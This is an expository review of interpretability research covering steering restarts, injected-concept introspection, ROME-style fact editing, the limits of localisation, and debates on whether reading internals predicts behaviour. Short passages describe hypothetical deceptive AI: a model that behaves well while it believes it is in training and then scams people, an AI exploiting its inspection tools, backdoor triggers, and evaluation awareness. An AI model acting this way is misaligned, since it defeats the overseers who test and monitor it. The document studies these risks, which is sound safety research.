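*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased the direction from which linear probes could read an object's spatial extent. After a single attention step, a probe could read the extent almost as well as in the normal run (R² of 0.909 against 0.912, where 1 is perfect). The network might have rebuilt the old signal or formed a different one that carries the same information. Testing a probe fitted to the normal run on the run with the erasure, without refitting it, would help to show which happened.

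*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a concept's vector to the residual stream and compared the result with the undisturbed stream in later layers. The cosine similarity between the two rose back towards 1. This alone doesn't show that the disturbance shrank, because similarity can also rise when later layers add the same vector to both streams. For example, [10, 0] and [10, 5] have a similarity of 0.89, and adding [20, 0] to both raises it to 0.99, even though they still differ by 5. But the paper also measured how much of the disturbance remained along the added vector, and this amount shrank from layer to layer. This is the closest of these results to a return to the same internal state. However, a network could remove a foreign signal without being able to restore a missing one.

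In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation. Among equally damaged sequences, they were more likely to succeed when their final-position activation was close to the one for the undamaged sequence (AUROC 0.80–0.95). These models had no MLPs, so they can't have used the mechanism behind plateaus in GPT-2. They probably relied on the surviving numbers, which usually determine the missing ones, much as the intact copies do in a repetition code. In five pretrained language models, closeness was less informative, and probes trained on the whole activation predicted success better.

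### Restarting under steering

Steering is a harder test, because researchers usually add the unwanted vector again at every new token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions, while steering them along SAE directions unrelated to the question. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each direction so that first attempts would average about 30.

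In one run, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model started writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still included an out-of-place mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

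Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models stayed below 1%. The study included only one large model, so the difference could be due to size, design or training. The scoring counted only explicit restarts, so it missed any cases where a model returned to the topic without one. Steering caused the restarts, since there were none in 7,892 trials without it.

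Steering may have caused the restarts only through its effect on the text. To check this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for steered runs on the same questions. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't have to detect anything unusual in its activations. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

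Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. For 447 successful restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text that the model wrote under steering:

| Text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the text after the restart, so having recent on-topic text to continue explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal resistance, or the words of the restart might be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage. Selection could also contribute, because a restart counts as successful only if the later attempt scored better, whereas nobody selected the other continuations for quality.

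McKenzie and colleagues then looked for SAE entries that contribute to restarts. They found 26 entries whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these entries to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random entries with similar activity did not lower it (4.2%). The 26 entries therefore contribute to some restarts, but most successful restarts did not depend on them. Only about half of the entries were clearly more active on off-topic text, so together they are not a neat detector of it. On 20 new questions, removing them reduced successful restarts from about 12 to 9 in samples of nearly 240, but these counts are too small to add much evidence.

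Llama-3.3-70B's rate of successful restarts rose to 14.8% when it was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

A restart recovers suitable text, but the researchers keep adding the vector, and the stray reference to Snell's law suggests that it still has an effect. Restarts are therefore poor evidence that the network restores a disturbed concept, though they may be useful to someone who wants an answer.

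### Reporting an inserted concept

A model might also detect the added vector before it affects the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. Lindsey made the vector for a word such as "dust" by subtracting the average activation for other words from the activation for "Tell me about dust". A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

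The vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that they did not just make "yes" more likely in general. The success rate was still 18% when Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. This instruction let the model mention the word without saying "yes", and so tested whether it had been saying "yes" only as a way to bring up the word.

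Some failures resemble the restarts under steering. When the vector for "amphitheaters" was injected, the model first answered that it detected nothing, then used the word where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer. Lindsey did not count such cases as successes because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Other researchers have found similar abilities in open models. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion weights identified which of ten positions in the text contained an added vector more often than the 10% expected from guessing. The effect of the prompt varies more between models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), background information about introspection lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped a Qwen model.

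Models can detect an injection without correctly identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could tell that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept. After further training, models in a study by Rivera and Africa detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images have to report separately what they see, whether there was an injection, and what was injected.

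A code that sends every bit only twice has a similar limit. A receiver who gets 01 knows there was an error, but can't tell whether the sender transmitted 00 or 11. A model that correctly named the inserted concept would know what to remove, but would still have to remove it. Researchers could test whether it does by measuring, in the same runs, whether the model reports the vector and how quickly later layers weaken it.

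## Correcting stored knowledge from outside

Self-repair and restarts happen within a single run. To correct a model permanently, for example when a fact is out of date, people usually change its weights. The error in this case is a falsehood rather than noise. Finding where a model stores a fact and rewriting it there would seem to be strong evidence that the model encodes the fact.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

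Much of the work on editing builds on an idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each neuron in an MLP as a small memory with a key and a value. The key k is the list of weights with which the neuron reads the layer's input x, and the value v is the vector that it writes to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

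A neuron therefore writes its value when the input points along its key, and writes nothing when the dot product is negative.

Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every neuron's passages. One neuron in layer 13, for example, responded to passages that break off in the middle of a time range. The neurons' values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value scored highest matched the next token of the neuron's strongest passage at most 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.0004% expected from guessing.

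A single neuron rarely determines the answer. On a typical input, 10–50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats MLPs as key-value memories and reaches the conclusion in its title.

### Rewriting one fact

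*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the MLP's whole output matrix W as a single key-value memory. The key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, and the value is the layer's output. The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can make GPT-2 XL place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

They first looked for where the fact is stored, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares two runs on the same prompt, here "The Space Needle is in downtown". In one run, noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle" makes "Seattle" less likely. Copying activations from the clean run into the noisy one then shows which activations make "Seattle" more likely again.

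Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised that probability to 15.0%. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

Editing the fact requires a new key and a new value. The key k′ is the average neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" across texts with different random beginnings. The value v′ is a layer output, chosen by search, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

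Let the columns of K be the keys already in memory and the columns of V their values, and assume that W is the best fit to WK = V. The edited matrix W′ should map k′ to v′ and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k′ = v′

Write C for KKᵀ, which records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Because W is the best fit, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives

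W′C = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ, so

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k′ = v′ determines the multipliers:

Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means.

In a two-dimensional example, let W be [1 0; 0 1] and the old keys [2, 0] and [0, 1], so that C is [4 0; 0 1]. Suppose the Space Needle's key is [1, 1], its present value is [1, 1] for Seattle, and the value for Paris is [1, 3]. Then C⁻¹k′ is [0.25, 1] and Λ is [0, 2] / 1.25 = [0, 1.6]. The edited matrix is

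W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 0.4 1.6] = [1 0; 0.4 2.6]

It maps [1, 1] to [1, 3], as required, but it also changes the output for [2, 0] by 0.8 and for [0, 1] by 1.6, a total squared error of 3.2. An update that ignored C and spread the change evenly over the two entries of the key would have a total squared error of 5. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a new key can overlap much less with most of the old ones.

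Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more likely than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this to 40.4%. The edits also affected free writing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him working with the physician Joseph Lister.

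However, each edit works in only one direction. Editing the model's answer to what the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer to what Seattle's landmark is, which needs a separate edit. This suggests that ROME changes what the model retrieves for a name, not a single record used to answer all related questions.

### Consequences of an edit

If a footballer changes teams, the league he plays in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits to test whether edits to a model carry over to related facts like this, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, but average accuracy for ROME and two other methods was still only 38–66%. The edits almost always carried over to other names for the same subject. They carried over to logical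 consequences much less often, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing the weights, by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. For a LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when it read the fact in the prompt, but not when the fact came from an edit to its weights.

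Newer editors have the same problem. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits about popular subjects with AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts weight changes to protect other knowledge. AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical consequences and 48% on questions that continue from the new fact, such as the profession of someone's new sibling. It scored zero on questions that describe the subject instead of naming it, such as asking about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (the musician Prince). SUIT's own method scored 26%, 50% and zero. One likely reason for the zeros is that the edit depends on a key formed at the subject's name, which never appears in these questions.

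These scores may even be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers to RippleEdits' questions about consequences appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can sometimes answer correctly by repeating part of that fact.

### Editing under realistic conditions

Editing is less reliable than early results suggested, even for the fact being edited. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions. The average success rate was 38.5%, whereas earlier tests had reported about 96%.

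Much of the difference comes from two practices in those tests. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it produces each next one, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, but then kept repeating his name. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, letting the model stop by itself lowered the success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%. In many of these failures, the edit had supplied the right answer, but the model could no longer give it without adding unwanted text.

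A sequence of edits does much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods' average success rate was about 9%. Fine-tuning did best at 40.5%, while ROME's rate was 0.1%. The average score on unrelated questions was only about 21%. New edits overwrote earlier ones and disturbed other knowledge, much as each new pattern disturbs the others in a Hopfield network.

### Encoded here, correctable elsewhere

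ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. If tracing does find where facts are stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer that ROME normally edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

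Those last two figures overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

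This means that knowing where a fact is encoded isn't enough to know which layer to change to correct it. It also weakens the reverse inference, from a successful edit to where the fact is encoded. Many interpretability studies make this inference when they confirm a location by changing it and watching the output. If the same change works elsewhere, its success is little evidence for that location.

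Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an edit that had made a model's answers more truthful. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then added the average difference between activations for true and false answers. The same kind of edit did much less at random heads, so the choice of heads seemed to matter. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits directly to favour truthful answers, edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the model's attention output weights. Five of 24 randomly picked heads were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

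Hase and colleagues attribute their finding to the way layers add their results to a shared stream, which lets an edit at one layer override information from another. Suppose several layers together add 5 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit elsewhere adds 10 to the score for "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", even though it still computes everything it did about Seattle. In their view, the two results are compatible because tracing shows where a run carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. The fact may still be encoded at the traced location, but that is no longer a reason to edit there.

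Others use better localisation methods to defend the link between locating facts and editing them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguished components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Editing the lookup components was more robust, because it kept the old information from entering the residual stream in any form. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons and reports better results than earlier methods based on causal tracing. These replies are plausible, because edits in many places can change one answer, but fewer of them may change everything that depends on it. Stricter tests of editing aren't enough to restore the link without better localisation, though, because Hase and colleagues got much the same results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects.

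### When the answer is readable but the output is wrong

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations while the model gives the wrong one. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether strengthening the internal signal could correct the output. They used 400 patient messages and notes, of which doctors had judged 144 to contain a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

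They tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. For the first they used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that people can adjust. The other three were on Qwen, and two of these added the average difference between activations for hazards that the model had caught and hazards it had missed. The best results in the main comparisons were:

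| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related SAE entries | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the difference at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the difference at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off the hazard concepts produced the result for Steerling-8B, but switching off random concepts corrected more cases (26 of 85). Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the SAE entries, but they didn't measure this. The SAE itself may have been the problem, because it used an average of 1,455 entries per token and so was not very sparse.

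Steering did best at layer 23 with a strength of 10. It was no better than a random direction at a strength of 1 and clearly better at 5, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at 10. They also counted only hazards in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether steering caused more false alarms on harmless messages.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on, and put the gap at 53 percentage points. They calculated the gap by subtracting the share of hazards flagged from an AUROC, which measures something different. The gap also depends on how they scored the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. About half of the answers first counted as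 misses had therefore flagged the hazard, and some of the apparent corrections may have been changes of wording.

The evidence for internal knowledge is also weaker than it looks. A probe on the first layer scored 0.96, so the words of the messages were probably enough to predict much of the answer. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and 66% of those contained hazards. The other half were real messages, and 6% of those did. A classifier given only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe within each half would help show whether it detects hazards or just the source of the case.

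The study also doesn't show that internal correction can't work. The direction added at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases, and the researchers did not report steering along that second direction. The type of edit may also matter, since Wang and Veitch found that adding average differences did little at heads where trained edits worked well. Basu and colleagues' study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't come with a reliable way to correct the output. They suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review. The probe would need to be accurate on new messages, but the model wouldn't need to use the signal.

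### Writing a fact so that later layers can use it

Internal correction has worked better where researchers first identified which signal the next step of the computation uses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied why models can repeat facts from fine-tuning but not reason with them. After training on the statement that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, a model answers correctly when asked about her citizenship. But if asked for her country's head of state, without writing out its reasoning, it often names that of her old country. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights recalled 97–100% of their new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such two-step questions, compared with a little over half with the original facts.

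To find the cause, Shi looked at the activation at the end of the phrase that describes the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning had not moved this activation closer to the model's own activation for the new country. Shi then replaced it with the unedited model's activation for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the training method. With the activation for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%.

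This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which an activation counts as wrong if moving it towards the truth improves the output. Shi's replacement was less precise than Harding requires, because it also brought in everything else in the activation for Japan. But it shows that the second step of the reasoning still worked and depended on which country the activation represented. Fine-tuning had mostly changed an answer and left the concept needed for the next step unchanged.

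Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read is the squared distance between the activation for "the country of citizenship of" the woman and the model's own activation for Japan, divided by the squared length of the Japan activation. L_keep penalises changes to the activation for the same phrase when it is about other people, and w sets the weight of both terms. Although the training used no two-step questions, accuracy on them rose to 62–71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original knowledge.

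The method still has side effects. Qwen2.5-7B retained only 66% of the facts about other subjects with the same relation, though this was better than the 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the main tests, Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each case, which avoids the damage that Yang and colleagues saw after many edits in a row. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, so the scoring would miss some of the rambling that Yang and colleagues found.

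In the unedited models, inserting the right entity helped in early and middle layers but not in late ones, where it came too late for the second step. A probe might detect the country equally well in all of these layers, so Shi couldn't have used one to find where a correction would work.

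## What encoding claims add to predictions of behaviour

Shi could check what an activation represented because the questions and their answers were known beforehand. People concerned with AI safety often also want to examine a model before its release and predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Some critics think this will rarely be possible for large models, however well researchers understand their internal signals.

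### Whether internals offer a shortcut

Peter Park made a general case of this kind in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). The argument has four steps:

1. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip the steps the system itself goes through. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position in the distant future without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often have no such shortcut for an ecosystem.
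2. Ecosystems are like this for three reasons. Nobody can list beforehand which features of the surroundings will matter, very many parts interact, and the system can enter states that never existed before.
3. Very large AI systems acting in complex surroundings plausibly have the same three features.
4. The most efficient way to predict such a system is therefore to run it in exactly those surroundings, and no reading of its internals can do better.

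Park accepts that simplified models can still make limited predictions. Ecologists, for example, can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest even if they don't know which tree will fill a given gap. For AI, Park expects useful models to come mainly from observed behaviour and basic principles such as game theory. Park recommends simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions an AI can take.

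Park calls the third step, an analogy, plausible but not proved. Even if it is right, the fourth step doesn't follow for every kind of prediction. Suppose a program keeps rearranging a deck of cards by a complicated rule. There may be no shortcut to finding the order of the cards after a million steps. But if the code shows that each step only swaps two cards, a reader knows the deck will still contain four aces. Reading the code answers this question better than running the program, because a run covers only the steps taken so far.

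Erik Jenner made a similar point in the comments. Someone who knew that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible continuations and prefers winning positions could predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. For safety, Jenner imagined finding a computation in an AI that seems to check whether the AI is still in a training environment. If changing the result of that check made the AI start scamming people, researchers would have learned something important without predicting any particular action. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in the argument that rules it out. Simply running the model might not reveal this danger, because a deceptive model might behave well until it has a real opportunity not to.

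Park agreed that such coarse facts might be available, but thought researchers would need extreme luck to find them quickly. Park also feared that an AI could exploit the tools used to inspect it and wanted researchers to keep their interpretability plans off the internet.

Beren Millidge questioned Park's comparison with neuroscience. Park had cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, as a warning. Millidge replied that one project's failure might only reflect bad management, and that networks are far easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's exact wiring, learning rule and training data, can read every activation, and can repeat an experiment on identical copies. Park thought better access would speed up research only moderately, because the system would still be just as irreducible.

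Beth Barnes objected that the argument would prove too much, because humans are also complex systems in complex surroundings, yet people predict each other fairly well from goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed completely, and said the main point had been how hard it is to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. That claim is much weaker than the fourth step, since it makes reading intentions from internals difficult rather than impossible in principle. Park defended the weaker claim with an example from biology. Animals evolved a drive for sex, which in some surroundings no longer serves reproduction. Scientists learned this almost entirely from behaviour, and still know little about which genes produce the drive.

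Richard Ngo noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions "likely to be valid" in new surroundings and sometimes for predictions "guaranteed to be valid". Hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, but chemistry predicts new cases well and ecology predicts them badly. Ngo thought that calling systems reducible or irreducible turns this matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it leaves Park with an empirical claim about how predictable networks are.

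Park's point about surroundings still holds despite these replies. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* makes the same point, arguing that advanced AI systems will learn as they act and move much of their thinking into the environment, so anyone reasoning about such a system would also need a model of that environment. An internal signal can show how a model would respond to a kind of situation, but not whether the situation will arise or what the response will lead to.

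### Errors at one level and at the next

Remmelt and Forrest Landry, a researcher whose work Remmelt edits, make a related argument that correcting errors at one level of a system is little evidence that they can be corrected at the next, because "error" means something different at each level. On a server, interference may flip a stored bit, which can be repaired from spare copies of the data. Checksums catch data corrupted in transit. Neither method helps against a virus, whose bits may be stored and transmitted perfectly. A virus scanner won't find a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a neural network through its training data.

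Landry adds that correcting errors leads to a regress. To correct a system's errors, something has to observe the system, model it, predict its behaviour, compare the prediction with a standard, and be able to act on the result. The corrector can also make mistakes, which something else would then have to correct.

The argument about levels is sound, and it applies directly to noise correction, which does not correct false beliefs or harmful plans. The regress argument is less convincing, because von Neumann's circuits work reliably even though the parts that take the votes can also fail, as long as failures are rare enough. But his proof assumes a definition of the correct signal, and there may be no agreed one for an AI's goals.

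One critic objected that at least six of Remmelt's fourteen reasons would apply equally to any computer program with inputs and outputs. Since people understand many programs well enough to use and repair them, those reasons can't show that nobody could usefully understand a network. Remmelt does explain why networks are harder to understand than ordinary software, though this is again a matter of degree. Their parts can interact in many more ways, no programmer gave them a readable structure, and their inputs are less restricted.

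Remmelt also thinks Park's term is too weak for ecosystems. Physical noise constantly affects them, so Remmelt calls them uncomputable, meaning that no computer could simulate them faithfully. If the same is true of an AI and its surroundings, running a copy of the AI isn't a fully reliable way to predict its behaviour either.

### From a readable signal to a prediction

Suppose someone predicts that a model will refuse to help with burglaries because it encodes whether a request is harmful. The prediction depends on several further claims:

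1. The signal is decodable: a simple probe can tell harmful from harmless requests, and does better than suitable controls.
2. The model uses it: changing the signal changes whether the model refuses.
3. It is stable: small disturbances and irrelevant changes of wording leave it as it was.
4. The model still uses it in new conditions, for example in another language or when it can control a computer.

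If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The fourth claim is the hardest to check, because researchers can't test conditions they haven't thought of.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give a clear example of an internal signal that didn't predict behaviour. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe, tested on logical structures it hadn't been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

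Most of this information had reached the model's output. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no", which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margin was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". If the margin averaged 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones, for example, subtracting 4 from every margin would make most answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single correction of this kind on other logical structures, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

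Someone who knew only that the model encoded validity would have predicted its answers badly, but knowing the threshold as well would have made the predictions perfect. The study also suggests using the scores of the possible answers as a baseline for claims about hidden knowledge, since they are available without a probe. In the version of the model with 8 billion weights, the probe improved on the margin by only 0.008.

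*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. For Llama 3.2 1B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.873, but the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time. The model often failed to give a usable answer, so the gap may be partly due to trouble following instructions.

A model's stated judgement could even be a poor guide to what it does. For example, a model might answer a question by describing an attack on a software project as harmful, but carry out such an attack when it helps with a separate task.

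### Predicting which answers are wrong

If the second claim in the chain matters, signals that a model uses should predict its behaviour in new conditions better than signals that are merely readable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether the model's answers were correct in five tasks:

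- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two given prices
- RAVEL, which asks for facts
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Huang and colleagues fitted their methods on ordinary versions of each task. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, for instance by adding typos or translating the prompt. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

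Their first method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that researchers have already proposed for the task. Distributed alignment search shows which part of the activation carries the algorithm's intermediate variable. For the sentences with two names, this variable is whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose the model answers "Mary" to an unfamiliar version of the sentence, and Mary comes first. The method copies the position signal from this run into runs on several other sentences that the model has already answered correctly. If the signal really means "first", each of those runs should now give its own first name. With k such runs, the score is

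f(x) = (number of runs that give the answer the algorithm predicts) / k

If eight out of ten runs do so, the score is 0.8. The method assumes that correct answers usually come from one systematic solution, so an answer that doesn't come from it is more likely to be wrong.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the activation, and uses the classifier's highest probability as the score. If the classifier gives "first" 97% and "second" 3%, the score is 0.97, whereas a split of 55% and 45% gives a score of 0.55 and makes the answer more doubtful. Neither method needs wrong answers as training examples.

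Huang and colleagues compared these methods with probes trained directly to predict correctness and with the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The table gives the AUROC for one change in each task. The confidence scores use the first words of the answer, and the probe uses the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
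|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, other language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| PriceTag, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

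Counterfactual simulation did best for eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the other methods failed. The probe at the last token scored 0.822 on ordinary sentences with two names, but only 0.444, which is worse than guessing, when Huang and colleagues rephrased the sentences.

The method worked less well where researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. On ordinary MMLU questions it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. Questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm covered only how the model selects an option. Value probing often did worse than counterfactual simulation.

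Signals that did better in swapping experiments, which test for causal use, generally predicted correctness better too. But some signals in early layers passed those tests almost perfectly and still predicted correctness poorly in new conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these signals easily whether or not its final answer is right, so they would not change when the model fails and could not predict the failure.

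These results are good evidence that knowing which signals a model uses helps to predict its errors when conditions change. They don't fully answer Park, because counterfactual simulation runs the model on the new input, and then on several others, before predicting whether the answer is right. It doesn't predict what the answer will be. It would still be useful to someone who has more answers than they have time to check.

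### Signs that are not causes

A signal may also predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The training data contained no strings such as ")(", which passes the first rule but fails the second. All of the models classified strings like those in training almost perfectly, so their accuracy on them didn't show which rule they had learned.

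Li and colleagues looked for attention heads whose pattern on familiar strings tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. In 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions, another attention pattern predicted whether a model had learned a rule based on sentence structure or word order.

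The researchers then forced the heads in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier symbols. If the heads implemented the nesting rule, this should have made the models worse at following it. It did for one type of head, but in models with another type, accuracy on the new strings rose. Heads of this second type predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. Similarly, a fever can indicate an infection without causing it, and may even help to fight it.

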